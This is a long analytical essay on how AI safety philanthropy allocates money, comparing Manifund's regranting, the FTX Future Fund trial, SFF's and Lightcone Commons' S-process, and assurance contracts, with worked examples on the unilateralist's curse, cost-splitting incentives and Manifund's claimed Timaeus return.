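As Manifund described its programme at launch in 2023, a donor pays money into the charity behind the platform, then chooses regrantors or lets Manifund's staff choose them. A regrantor looks for projects among people they know or among the proposals that anyone can post on the site, and usually talks to the applicant before deciding the amount. Manifund publishes the names, the sum and the regrantor's reasons, so people whose work has to stay private need another funder. The staff check that the grant is legal and fits the charity's mission, but leave the regrantor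 to judge the project's merits. According to Manifund (2025), the money can reach the recipient's bank account within a week of the recommendation. Large donors pay an extra 5 percent towards the platform's costs.

### The FTX Future Fund's trial

The Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the first to try regranting on a large scale. In February 2022 it offered 21 regrantors budgets, typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars, to spend within about six months (Future Fund, 2022). By that summer it had more than 100 regrantors and had set aside over $100 million for them. Its staff screened each recommendation mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually answered within 72 hours.

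Beckstead and colleagues reported in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (2022) that the regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million by mid-June. Eleven of at least $500,000 accounted for $23 million of that, while 110 of less than $50,000 totaled about $2 million. One of these smaller grants was $37,500 to Thomas Kwa for AI safety research. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants.

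The staff spent less than half as much time per dollar on regranting as on their open call, which drew over 1,700 applications, but they did not say whether this included the regrantors' own time. They thought they would not otherwise have known about most of the projects. However, about 80 percent of the money went to grants that they would probably have been happy to make themselves. Regrantors were therefore mostly useful for finding projects, and only around $6 million went to projects that the staff might have turned down.

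The fund planned to review the grants systematically after the trial ended in October, but FTX collapsed in November. Four years later, Young (2026) asked in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* which of the grants had done the most harm, because he sensed the field was returning to that style of funding.

Manifund started with about $2 million, most of it from one anonymous donor, and gave 14 regrantors between $50,000 and $400,000 each. It published its regrantors' names, whereas the Future Fund had kept its own regrantors' names private. It also didn't pay its regrantors, partly because Austin Chen, its cofounder, suspected that the Future Fund's payments, which were based on the volume and quality of grants, had created bad incentives.

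### Why one optimist is enough

Suppose the five experts who disagreed about the long shot each have $100,000 to regrant. The optimist can fund it without the consent of the other four, one of whom values it no more than the steady project and three of whom value it less. The long shot gets funded whenever the optimist sees the proposal and has enough money left. It had no chance under ordinary panel scoring and a 60 percent chance with golden tickets.

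The optimist might not want to spend a whole year's budget on one project. Manifund encourages grants of $5,000 to $50,000, so the optimist might pay $20,000 for a first test and ask other regrantors to help fund the rest.

A regrantor can also fund people who have not applied for anything. Joel Becker writes in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that three of his first eight grantees asked for money only because he prompted them. One was Robert Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious, who was unsure whether to ask AI companies for help with his experiments. Becker paid him $7,200 for five weeks of research. Long founded Eleos AI a year later, and it has since raised more than $2 million.

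### The unilateralist's curse

The same freedom lets bad projects through. Suppose a project like the long shot costs $100,000 but has only a 1 percent chance of success, which makes it worth $60,000, and each regrantor has a one in twenty chance of wrongly estimating its chance of success at 20 percent. If five regrantors consider it, at least one will fund it 23 percent of the time. With 22 regrantors, the number Manifund has had so far, this rises to 68 percent, and with 100 it is over 99 percent. Each regrantor judges just as well in a larger group, but more of them could make the mistake.

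Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have released wild rabbits, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought in 1859 that a few rabbits could do little harm. If each of N people independently has a probability p of wrongly thinking that an action is good, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one of the paper's examples, each person has a 16 percent chance of misjudging a harmful action. With four people, someone acts about half the time, and with ten people, 82 percent of the time. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased, because the person with the highest estimate of the action's value decides, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high.

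The expected loss from a project that is only poor value is $40,000, but a harmful project could do far more damage. In the earlier panel example, each reviewer had a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving one, which gave a 41 percent chance that at least one of the five would do so. With 22 regrantors, that chance rises to 90 percent. It falls to 36 percent if each regrantor looks at only one proposal in five, but an applicant whom several regrantors have refused has every reason to ask the others. When someone requested a list of the Future Fund's regrantors, Ryan Carey replied that publishing it would make the system easy to game and leave it open to individuals funding harmful projects.

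As remedies, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could act alone share what they know, or hold a vote and accept the result. A vote among the five experts would reject the long shot as well as the bad project. Another remedy is for each person to raise their own standard by asking what it means that nobody else has acted.

How far a regrantor should defer depends on how much they know. In the earlier batch of 100 risky proposals, one has a 20 percent chance of success and the rest have a 1 percent chance. A grant is worth making if it has at least a 3.5 percent chance of going to the 20 percent proposal. The table compares a regrantor who has only read the proposal with one who has supervised the applicant. In the last column, four other regrantors have read the proposal and turned it down.

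| Regrantor | Chance of recognising the good proposal | Chance of wrongly liking a poor one | Chance that a proposal they like is the good one | The same, after four others refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has read the proposal | 20% | 5% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| Has supervised the applicant | 50% | 1% | 34% | 20% |

When others have refused to fund a proposal, a regrantor who has only read it should turn it down too, because their refusals push the grant below the funding bar. A regrantor who has supervised the applicant should fund it anyway. Regranting therefore works best when regrantors fund people whose work they know well, and worst when they back a stranger's proposal that others have rejected for good reasons.

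One objection to this kind of deference is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who ignored their peers. Bostrom and colleagues accept that this may be true, and argue that if institutions already discourage people from acting alone, the unilateralist's curse may bring the amount of independent action closer to the right level. Grant panels do seem to be too hard on long shots, so a few regrantors with small budgets may well correct more errors than they add. This argument is much weaker for harmful projects, because there is no similar evidence that funders are too cautious about harm.

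In one of Manifund's early grants, the regrantor Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, to pilot a new test of AI models' abilities. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review of Manifund's own programme, Richardson (2025) worried that companies could use such tests to train more capable models. The proposal was confidential, so other regrantors and donors had little information to judge the risk. Richardson also noted that people in the field disagree about whether speeding up AI capabilities is harmful.

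### Where Manifund's money went

By mid-2026 Manifund's regrantors had given $5.1 million in 331 grants to 201 projects, an average of about $15,000 per grant, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. They gave about $2 million in the latest cycle, from April 2025 to June 2026.

| Size of grant, 2025 cycle | Number | Total | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 or less | 110 | About $540,000 | 27% |
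| Over $10,000 and under $50,000 | 26 | About $600,000 | 30% |
| $50,000 or more | 10 | About $845,000 | 43% |

Three established organisations received $615,000, or 31 percent of the money. Forethought, which studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, got $365,000 from five regrantors. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong, got $135,000, and Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, got $115,000. None of these grants paid an independent researcher to try a risky technical idea.

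Manifund had advised its regrantors to make grants that were "local, small & fast", and to be wary of organisations that had already raised more than $1 million, because large funders should know about those. Regrantors had reasons for departing from this advice to fund Lightcone. Lauren Mangla wrote that it has a harder time than others getting money from the usual funders. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of what he had left, although he had meant to support individuals studying scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals.

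Other regrantors used their freedom to fund riskier work. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, put $80,000 of his $100,000 into two speculative research projects. In 2023, Joseph Bloom, an alignment researcher who had already worked independently for six months, received $25,000 to continue for another six. He released SAE Lens, a software library that many interpretability researchers use, and now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute.

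### Did $143,000 grow 53-fold?

Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside an AI model during training, is Manifund's best-known success. Four regrantors gave it $143,200 in August 2023 for a planned six-month project, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $455,000 that autumn. Coefficient Giving gave it $3.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new alignment nonprofit that received $160 million from Coefficient.

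Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats Timaeus as if it had been a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20 percent of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023. The result is a 53-fold return, which would make the regrantors' stake worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting in total.

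A company's share price rises when investors expect it to earn more, whereas Coefficient's $160 million pays for future salaries and computing. The size of the grant therefore shows how much work Coefficient wants done and how far it trusts the people doing it. This is some evidence that Timaeus did well, but it does not measure the value of what Timaeus discovered. Similarly, a $5 million grant to the long shot's researcher next year would not mean that a proof had been found.

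The calculation also overstates what a startup investor would earn, because early investors own a smaller share after each new round. If Timaeus had sold 20 percent of itself in each of the three later years, the first backers would have kept about half of their original share. They would have a 27-fold return and a stake worth $3.9 million, less than the whole regranting budget. The 20 percent credit is also a guess, though Manifund calls it conservative because about half of Resolution's founders came from Timaeus. If the right figure were below 14 percent, the stake would be worth less than the budget even without dilution.

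Manifund chose the example after seeing how it turned out. Comparing the return with the entire budget fairly accounts for this, since the budget includes the cost of every failure. But the comparison is still weak evidence of the regrantors' skill. If each of the 201 projects had a 1 percent chance of doing this well no matter who picked it, there would be an 87 percent chance of at least one such success.

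The hardest question is what would have happened without the regrants. Timaeus founder Jesse Hoogland says they let the team start months earlier, and he is fairly sure that the public endorsements helped it win later funding. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have got the other money anyway. If the regrants raised its chance of getting started by 10 percentage points, they would deserve credit for $3.2 million of the $32 million, plus whatever the earlier start was worth. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* draws the opposite lesson from the same merger, concluding from a proposal Timaeus posted in 2024 that the large institutional grants heavily dilute the effect of small ones.

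Timaeus seems to be less of a consensus pick than its number of regrantors suggests. Manifund reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, funded it first, and that two of the others added money because of his endorsement. Richardson counts support from several regrantors as extra evidence that a project is good, but that evidence is weaker when some of them rely on another's judgment.

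### Less suitable grants and conflicts of interest

Besides the Epoch grant, Richardson considered two others poor fits for regranting. In one, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French organisation working on AI risk management. Richardson feared its inexperienced leaders were expanding too fast. Gleave stood by the grant because SaferAI was one of very few policy groups with any influence in the EU and could not take Open Philanthropy's money.

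Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 to one of the center's own projects, a publication now called AI Frontiers. Richardson thought the project was promising, but pointed out that a donor who admires the center can give to it directly. A regranting budget is meant to use Hendrycks's judgement of other people's work. Hendrycks objected that the publication was only weeks old, and that an earlier grant of his with similar features would be a better test. That grant, $190,000 for a set of questions for measuring a model's dangerous knowledge, is now on Manifund's list of its greatest successes. The project did well, but donors had no independent opinion to rely on when Hendrycks chose it.

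The three grants total $550,000, nearly four times what Timaeus received. Chen said each was a large sum from one very busy regrantor to an organisation that already had money, though not a bad grant. None of the three funded risky research that failed, so the review provides little evidence of how often regrantors' risky grants fail.

Manifund's staff also had a conflict of interest. At the launch they gave $50,000 budgets to Chen and to Rachel Weinberg, who was writing the site's software and had just married him. An anonymous commenter called this close to corrupt. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad and that nobody would have hired her as a grantmaker, but said that making grants herself had helped her improve the site and that Manifund had told its main donor in advance. She was later one of the four regrantors who backed Timaeus.

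No panel can outvote a regrantor who favours a friend, so the main safeguard is that the regrantor's reasons are public. Mangla disclosed that she was working with Lightcone when she gave it money, and Larsen also disclosed a conflict of interest. Readers can discount a recommendation if they know about a conflict, but they can do little if nobody discloses it.

### Whom the regrantors know

Hubinger knew that Timaeus was worth backing partly because he had mentored Hoogland in the MATS training programme. Regranting is useful because it draws on this kind of private knowledge, but for the same reason it favours people with connections. An equally good researcher whom no regrantor has worked with is like the stranger in the table above, and should expect more refusals.

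Anyone can post a proposal on Manifund, but Becker guessed that regrantors first found most of the funded projects elsewhere. His own record was more mixed. He had expected his large professional network to be his main advantage, but only one of his eight grants came from asking people in it for recommendations, and only one from private knowledge he already had. He thinks networks produce ideas mainly through in-person conversations, and that $50,000 is too little for the opportunities people tend to mention, such as starting an organisation.

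Critics of the 2023 launch complained that nearly all the regrantors came from the same circles around San Francisco, and Chen and Weinberg agreed. One regrantor, who lived in Latin America, replied that his location had almost no effect on what he funded. This suggests that a funder needs to recruit people with different contacts, and that recruiting people who live in different places may not be enough.

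Since then, new regrantors have come partly from the same network. Several of the 2025 regrantors had earlier received Manifund grants, and all three reviewers in grantmaking.ai's summer round, Leech, Kidd and Abramovitch, are also regrantors. An applicant they turn down there will meet the same people on Manifund. Manifund (2026) published a list of 34 people it would like as regrantors and acknowledged that it needed more people with unusual networks. The one person it named as having such a network was a student on leave to work at Constellation, where two earlier regrantors have also worked.

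### Rewards for good picks

Manifund asks regrantors to volunteer about five hours a month. Becker found that reputation was enough to make him careful, and lists "not wanting to look dumb publicly" among his motives. But regrantors don't risk that embarrassment by making no grants. Three of the first ten regrantors announced for 2025 do not appear among the cycle's 146 grants, while two others, Becker and Neel Nanda, directed about 40 percent of the money.

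Regrantors can also wait for one another, as donors do. Chen recalls that everyone thought Timaeus and Apollo were obviously good, but nobody was sure whose budget the money should come from. Becker sometimes made a small grant early, partly to break such deadlocks.

The main reward for regrantors is a bigger budget. The Future Fund topped up its most active regrantors, and Manifund (2026) hopes to raise $5 million, enough to give 15 people with good track records $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each, with money left over for increases. It compares this to successful founders becoming investors, which gives more say to people who have been right before. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. If so, topping up a regrantor's budget has a drawback, because they have probably already funded their best ideas. Becker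 expects each regrantor's returns to fall quickly for this reason.

It is also unclear how to recognise a good pick within a year or two. By then, a regrantor will usually have a success to show from a steady project but rarely from a long shot. As in Manso's model of exploration, rewarding early success would push regrantors towards low-risk projects.

Manifund and Becker both point to later funding as evidence of good judgement, and the Future Fund based part of regrantors' pay on whether it later funded the same projects itself. This gives an answer sooner, but it rewards regrantors for guessing what large funders will like. The easiest way to score well is to fund something Coefficient would have discovered a few months later. Regrantors get no credit for a project that no large funder ever likes, even if they were right about it. Commenters on the Timaeus calculation wanted large funders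 to repay the early backers of projects they later support, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund already has a related scheme. Repayment would stop small funders from holding back when they expect a large one to pay, but it would also reward them for guessing what large funders will like.

### Regrantors with their own money

In 2026 Manifund began inviting people to regrant their own money if they had at least $50,000 to give away. It provides the same fiscal sponsorship and paperwork for these grants as for others. It also lets donors make loans or buy shares in companies, and generally returns any proceeds to the donor's account for further grants. Jueyan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, has used Manifund to lend $400,000 to one research company and invest $400,000 in another.

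Manifund is also asking AI company employees to pay part of their own regranting budgets, now that many of them have shares they can sell. Six of the 34 people on its list work at Anthropic. Company employees know which problems their colleagues are stuck on and which junior researchers do good work, but they also own shares in companies whose models independent researchers may criticise. Nanda of Google DeepMind and Ethan Perez of Anthropic already directed about $560,000, or 28 percent, of the 2025 cycle, with more than half of that going to Forethought.

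People who give away their own money have a stronger reason to choose carefully than people spending a donor's money. But they can make grants because they are rich, whatever their record as grantmakers, and no donor can take away their budgets after a run of bad or self-interested grants.

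## The S-process: combining evaluators and splitting costs among funders

Regrantors can back an idea that everyone else doubts, but when several of them like the same project, each may wait for another to pay. The S-process lets experts disagree and uses software to work out who pays for what. The S stands for "simulation", because participants can see how the grants would change if someone's opinions or budget changed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), founded in 2019 and financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, uses the process for its main grant rounds. In July 2026 Lightcone Commons opened a similar process to other donors.

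### From curves to grants

An evaluator states how valuable one more dollar would be to each project, given how much money the project already has. The value falls as the project receives more money, because a project normally covers its most important costs first. The scale is arbitrary because the software compares each value only with the same evaluator's other values.

Suppose an evaluator has $150,000 to direct and likes a testing laboratory and a training programme. The evaluator values the laboratory's first dollar at 10 points and the programme's at 6. The value of each further dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $200,000 for the laboratory and $300,000 for the programme. The software gives the first $80,000 to the laboratory, which brings the value of its next dollar down to 6 points. It then divides the remaining $70,000 so that the value of the next dollar stays equal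 for both, with $20,000 going to the laboratory and $50,000 to the programme. At that point another dollar would be worth 5 points at either.

Funders draw the same kind of curve for evaluators. A funder may place a very high value on the first dollars an evaluator directs and a lower value on later ones, because the evaluator's best ideas already have money by then. The software sends each small sum to the evaluator whom the funder values most at that moment, and from there to that evaluator's best remaining project. It then lowers the values and repeats until the money runs out. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes the same thing as a "funding order", a list of what each participant would pay for first, second and so on. Funders on Habryka's platform can put projects directly into their orders alongside evaluators.

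Once the curves exist, calculating what a larger budget would fund takes almost no extra work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reran its 2025 round with an extra $5 million and published the results in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* for other donors to use.

### One enthusiast against an average

Suppose the five experts who disagreed about the long shot are evaluators for a funder with $300,000, who trusts them equally and lets each direct $60,000. They can choose the long shot or any of nine steady projects. The optimist expects $12 of results per dollar from the long shot and $1.20 from a steady project, so the optimist puts all $60,000 into the long shot. The expert who put its chance of success at 2 percent expects $1.20 per dollar from either kind of project, and can add the missing $40,000 without expecting worse results. The other $200,000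 pays for two steady projects.

The three grants are worth $540,000 if the long shot's chance of success is 5 percent, and $300,000 if it is 1 percent. A panel that chose by average score would have funded three steady projects, worth $360,000.

If the second expert had also doubted the long shot, it would have received only $60,000, and a proof attempt with three-fifths of its funding may produce nothing useful. Curves that value each extra dollar less than the one before describe such projects badly, because the last dollar matters as much as the first. The optimistic expert would have to persuade a colleague or spend $20,000 on a first test.

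Averaging the evaluators' curves would have left the long shot unfunded. The evaluators don't share a common scale, so someone has to adjust their numbers before averaging them, or the evaluator who writes the biggest numbers has the most influence. If each evaluator's favourite counts as 1, the long shot averages 0.70 and a steady project 0.82, so all $300,000 goes to steady projects.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) includes such an average in its own rounds. It calls its evaluators recommenders, and its software adds a "Synthetic Mean Recommender" whose curves average everyone else's, with equal influence for each person. According to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, this recommender accounted for $3.58 million of the round's $34.33 million. None of that money went to 57 of the 88 projects that won grants, and 42 percent of it went to three established organisations: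 FAR.AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

The human recommenders spread their money more widely. SFF divides them into a Main Track of six people and Freedom and Fairness Tracks of three each. Of the 88 grants, 33 drew on only one track, though several people in that track may have agreed on the project, so these grants were not necessarily one person's choice. SFF says it favours projects "that at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and it marks grants that other recommenders publicly disowned. Zig Zag Technology was recommended for $30,000 despite one such objection, and Ovelle Bio for $667,000 despite at least two.

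Independent researchers, however, did not depend on one enthusiastic supporter. Four of the 2025 grants, totaling $1.28 million, went to people running research under their own names outside a university: Sam Eisenstat, David Lorell, James Payor and John Wentworth. All four had support from both the Main and Freedom Tracks. They received under 4 percent of the round but nearly 8 percent of the Synthetic Mean's money. Averaging seems to hurt ideas that divide the evaluators, whether or not the researchers are independent.

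### Splitting the bill

When two funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose funder A has $300,000 and wants a project to receive $100,000, while funder B has $100,000 and wants it to receive $150,000. Both want to fund the first $100,000, so A pays $75,000 and B pays $25,000. B then pays the last $50,000 alone. The project gets $150,000, and A has $225,000 left.

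The rule is meant to stop donors from waiting for each other to give first. Investors in a company want to be first, when a dollar buys the most shares, but donors to charity want to be last, according to Lightcone Commons. Under the S-process, neither A nor B has to go first because the software calculates both contributions at once.

Small donors gain a lot from this. At launch, Habryka listed tentative budgets totaling about $24 million, ranging from $10 million for Tallinn to roughly $100,000 for Andreas Stuhlmüller. If all of the funders wanted to fund the same $100,000 project, Tallinn would pay about $41,000 and Stuhlmüller about $400.

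A small donor's money also partly funds other people's priorities. Without B, funder A would have paid the whole $100,000. B's $75,000 raises the project's funding by only $50,000, because A contributes $25,000 less and spends it elsewhere. B may not mind if A chooses grants well, but a donor who joins to support one neglected researcher should check how much others would have given that researcher anyway.

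### What a funder can gain by hiding

With this cost split, a funder can gain by misreporting its preferences. Green and Laffont's theorem implies that no rule whose payments exactly cover the costs can be both truthful and efficient, and A has two easy ways to save money at B's expense.

| | A is honest | A leaves the project out of its order | A brings only $100,000 to the round |
|---|---|---|---|
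| A pays | $75,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| B pays | $75,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| The project receives | $150,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| A has left | $225,000 | $300,000 | $250,000 |
| B has left | $25,000 | $0 | $0 |

If A pretends not to care about the project, B spends its whole budget on it, and A gets exactly the funding level it wanted without paying anything. A could also keep $200,000 outside the round for its other interests. The software would then treat A and B as equals and charge each of them half the cost of the part they share. A would save another $10,000 in fees, because funders pay 3 percent to the platform and 2 percent to evaluators on top of their grants.

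Lightcone Commons describes the split as "not a perfect algorithm" but "good enough". Its safeguards depend mostly on the funders watching one another. They can simulate how they would share each bill, and if one changes its budget or order before the round closes, the others can respond. The round ends only when everyone approves. A funder who then fails to pay within two months can never take part again. Habryka has also reserved the right to broker a compromise or remove a funder if the changes keep repeating without reaching agreement.

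These rules make it risky for a funder to drop an obviously attractive project, because another funder may notice and drop it too. They do little to stop a funder from bringing less money, which would be hard to call lying, because funders commit nothing in advance and can join or leave as they like.

Evaluators can use the same strategy by leaving out a project that they expect a colleague to fund. They gain less from exaggerating. If the optimist multiplies every value by ten, the optimist's own choices stay the same. Ranking one project higher pushes another down, so, as with golden tickets, evaluators who overstate one project give less to their other favourites.

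### Money before the round

An SFF round takes six to eight months, so the fund also gives people it selects, called Speculators, budgets for making early grants. Around 40 Speculators hold roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each, according to Manifund, and most recipients get their money within a month of approval. If the later round recommends the same project, SFF deducts the early grant from the recommendation and refunds the Speculator's budget. If the recommenders don't fund it, the grantee keeps the money and the Speculator has less to give next time.

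The Speculator's budget therefore carries the risk that rounds won't repay its grants. For example, if rounds repay 90% of what a Speculator grants, a $400,000 budget can eventually support $4 million of early grants, but if they repay only half, it can support $800,000. Speculators who want to keep granting have to predict what recommenders will like, much as some regrantors learn to guess what large foundations will fund.

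Speculators have to predict which projects recommenders will support, which can put long shots at a disadvantage. The S-process reduces this problem compared with a panel, because a Speculator who pays $20,000 for a first test needs only one recommender to agree, provided the funder trusts that recommender with enough money.

In 2025, seven organisations received early grants that exceeded the amounts recommenders later chose for them by a total of $590,000. The largest gap was at the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, which had received $235,000 and was later recommended for $85,000. SFF let the larger sums stand. The published excess covers only these seven organisations, so it omits any early grants to applicants who were rejected outright in the round, and the Speculators' true losses may have been higher.

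Speculators also largely decide who gets into the round. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's guidance for 2026, more than 95 percent of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. Recommenders can add an applicant themselves but rarely do. An unknown applicant with a high-risk project therefore usually has to win over one Speculator and then one recommender.

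Lightcone Commons has dropped this entry requirement. Its equivalent of a Speculator is a direct grantor, whom a funder invites to spend a budget without waiting for the round. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project goes back to the grantor's budget. Habryka also encourages funders to give more to grantors whose choices turn out well, and to refund part of the cost when a project narrowly misses the cut, so that grantors lose less money by backing projects that the evaluators find interesting but not quite good enough.

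### SFF's 2026 round

SFF's rounds keep growing past their estimates. The table compares the estimate with the total that SFF expected to pay out, including early grants.

| Round | Estimate | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $9–21 million | $21.3 million |
| 2024 | $5–16 million | $19.9 million |
| 2025 | $10–20 million | $34.9 million |
| 2026 | $14–28 million | $63.6 million |

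The 2023 total includes $9.6 million from a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Recommendations in the 2026 round totalled $63.13 million across 115 grants, and the rest of the payout came from early grants that exceeded the recommendations. Dustin Moskovitz joined as a second funder and paid $29.03 million of the recommended sum, but Tallinn's $34.10 million alone exceeded the top of the estimate. The curves may encourage funders to give more than estimated, because they show what another million would buy before funders settle their budgets.

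Money was also split unevenly between evaluators. In 2026, the Freedom Track's three recommenders, out of twelve in the round, directed $31.22 million, about half the total, against an estimate of $2–4 million. The Main Track's six recommenders directed $13.49 million, the Fairness Track $8.02 million and the Synthetic Mean $10.40 million. The difference has little to do with the tracks' themes, because recommenders can choose projects from any track. In 2025, the Freedom Track's recommenders directed $13.99 million, but applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million from the whole round. The funders probably put a high value on further dollars directed by those particular recommenders.

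The organisers had trouble turning these choices into grants. Ethan Ashkie runs Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that operates the process. In September he wrote that it had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". The company had also declined to handle some grants that recommenders wanted to make. It does not want to fund work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI, or to work with people who spread messages advocating violence.

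One enthusiastic evaluator is enough for the software to recommend a grant, but funders can overrule the result and refuse to pay. SFF also set up a panel of nine outside organisations and asked it for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. The company described the panel in some messages as able to approve or veto grants, but later said this was wrong. After SFF withdrew its recommendation for Wentworth in October, he kept the Speculation Grant he had already received.

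Such a check is useful because the S-process, like regranting, offers little protection against harmful projects. An evaluator who thinks a project is dangerous can argue against it and give it nothing, but cannot cancel a colleague's support. Evaluators do see one another's objections before any money is granted, which regrantors often don't.

Conflicts of interest are also hard to avoid when the evaluators work in the field. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a Main Track recommender in 2025, when the institute received $1.6 million. About 97 percent of that came from the Freedom Track, which is consistent with his leaving the decision to others.

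### Lightcone Commons' first round

Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, expected participants to give $15–25 million in the first round. Tallinn's $10 million depended on other funders contributing as much, and those funders' tentative budgets came to about $14 million. By 1 November the platform expected to distribute about $45 million, and it has since announced that the grants are decided. One grant is $275,000 from several funders to Manifold Markets, a forecasting site.

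The platform requires less work from applicants and evaluators than SFF does. Applicants answer four short groups of questions, and individuals can apply without first finding a fiscal sponsor, which SFF requires. SFF's recommenders have to skim every application that received a Speculation Grant, whereas Lightcone's evaluators can ignore subjects they don't know. Lightcone's evaluators also see star ratings from its staff and a score from Pangram, which detects AI-written text. An applicant with no reputation may therefore depend on a staff member's first impression, although evaluators can disregard the ratings.

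Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money they direct. If all $45 million went through the fifteen evaluators at the full rate, they would earn $60,000 each on average. Habryka estimates that a new evaluator needs at least 60 to 80 hours for the first round. The fee pays for careful work, but it also gives evaluators a reason to recommend what rich funders already like. The rate is the same for risky and steady projects, so evaluators lose nothing by backing a risky one unless a funder trusts them less for it.

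Habryka plans to move Lightcone Commons from quarterly to monthly rounds, which he thinks would cut the average wait for a decision to two or three weeks. In SFF's 2026 round, applicants who met the April deadline waited more than five months for results. SFF and Lightcone Commons still share many people. Tallinn and Moskovitz were the largest named funders of both, and Soares and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, both SFF recommenders in 2025, are among Lightcone's fifteen evaluators. A researcher whom SFF rejects can get a faster second decision from Lightcone Commons, but partly from the same people.

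## Assurance contracts and refund bonuses

The S-process assumes that every extra dollar does some good, so it can leave a project like the long shot with three-fifths of its budget and no results. An assurance contract avoids this because donors pay only if their pledges reach the target by a deadline. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works this way.

### Why a refund is not enough

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, imagines a town that must build a six-foot dike before a river floods. People may stay home because they expect others to do the work, which is free riding. Even people who would never knowingly free ride may stay home because they expect too few others to come and don't want to waste their effort. If the mayor promises to start only when enough people have gathered, nobody risks working for nothing. If the mayor will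 start only when everyone has come, nobody can benefit from free riding either, because the dike won't be built without them.

*Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) studied the same idea with money. Suppose the four donors who value the steady project at $60,000, $30,000, $20,000 and $10,000 pledge exactly its $100,000 cost between them, and none pledges more than the project is worth to them. None of them can do better by changing only their own pledge, because a smaller one would leave the project unfunded and a larger one would waste money. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium.

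But nobody pledging is also an equilibrium. If the other three offer nothing, the largest donor would have to pay $100,000 for something worth $60,000 to them. The promise of a refund makes pledging safe, but gives nobody a reason to pledge to a campaign they expect to fail. In a town of 25 people where everybody has to help, Tabarrok counts more than 33 million equilibria, and the town builds its dike in only one of them. If signing up takes even a little effort, people who expect the campaign to fail will not pledge, and so it fails.

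Bagnoli and Lipman argued that sensible donors would avoid such failures. Nobody gains by pledging more than the project is worth to them, so the three smaller donors will offer at most $60,000 in total. The largest donor can work out that any pledge under $40,000 is bound to fail. If donors rule out pointless pledges like these and allow for a small chance that others make mistakes, the only equilibria left are those in which they fund the project. The proof assumes that donors know what the project is worth to one another. Donors who don't may gamble on a smaller pledge, and if several do, the campaign fails.

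### Paying donors when a campaign fails

Tabarrok's solution was to pay the people who signed if the contract fails. Suppose 50 donors each expect $2,400 of value from the steady project. The organiser asks each for $2,000, needs all 50 to sign, and promises $50 to each signer if anyone refuses.

| | The other 49 all sign | Somebody else refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The donor signs | Gains $400 | Gains $50 |
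| The donor refuses | Gains nothing | Gains nothing |

Signing is better whatever the others do, which makes it a dominant strategy and gives the dominant assurance contract its name. In theory, everybody signs and the organiser never pays the $50. Tabarrok compares this to deposit insurance, which prevents bank runs because depositors know they would get their money back.

Signing is a dominant strategy only if the project needs every donor to sign. If 49 of 50 signatures were enough, a donor who expected the other 49 to sign would do better to refuse and benefit for free. The project should still go ahead, because 49 people signing is an equilibrium, but the contract does not determine which donor contributes nothing.

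Organisers also rarely know what a project is worth to each donor. Tabarrok worked out the most profitable contract for an organiser who knows only the range of possible values. If each donor's value is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum, the contract succeeds about half the time. In an example where most values lie close to the average, it succeeds more than 99 percent of the time. This favours the steady project, because donors probably disagree much less about its value than about the long shot's.

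Zubrickas (2014), in *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses*, let donors choose how much to pledge. If the campaign fails, they share a fixed bonus pool in proportion to their pledges. Chandra, Gujar and Narahari (2016), in *Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects*, set out what a donor receives, which in simpler symbols is:

- v − x, if X is at least C
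- (x / X) × B, if X is less than C

v is what the project is worth to the donor, x is the donor's pledge, X is the total of all pledges, C is the target and B is the bonus pool. If nobody else pledges, a donor who pledges one dollar collects the whole pool, so zero pledges is no longer an equilibrium.

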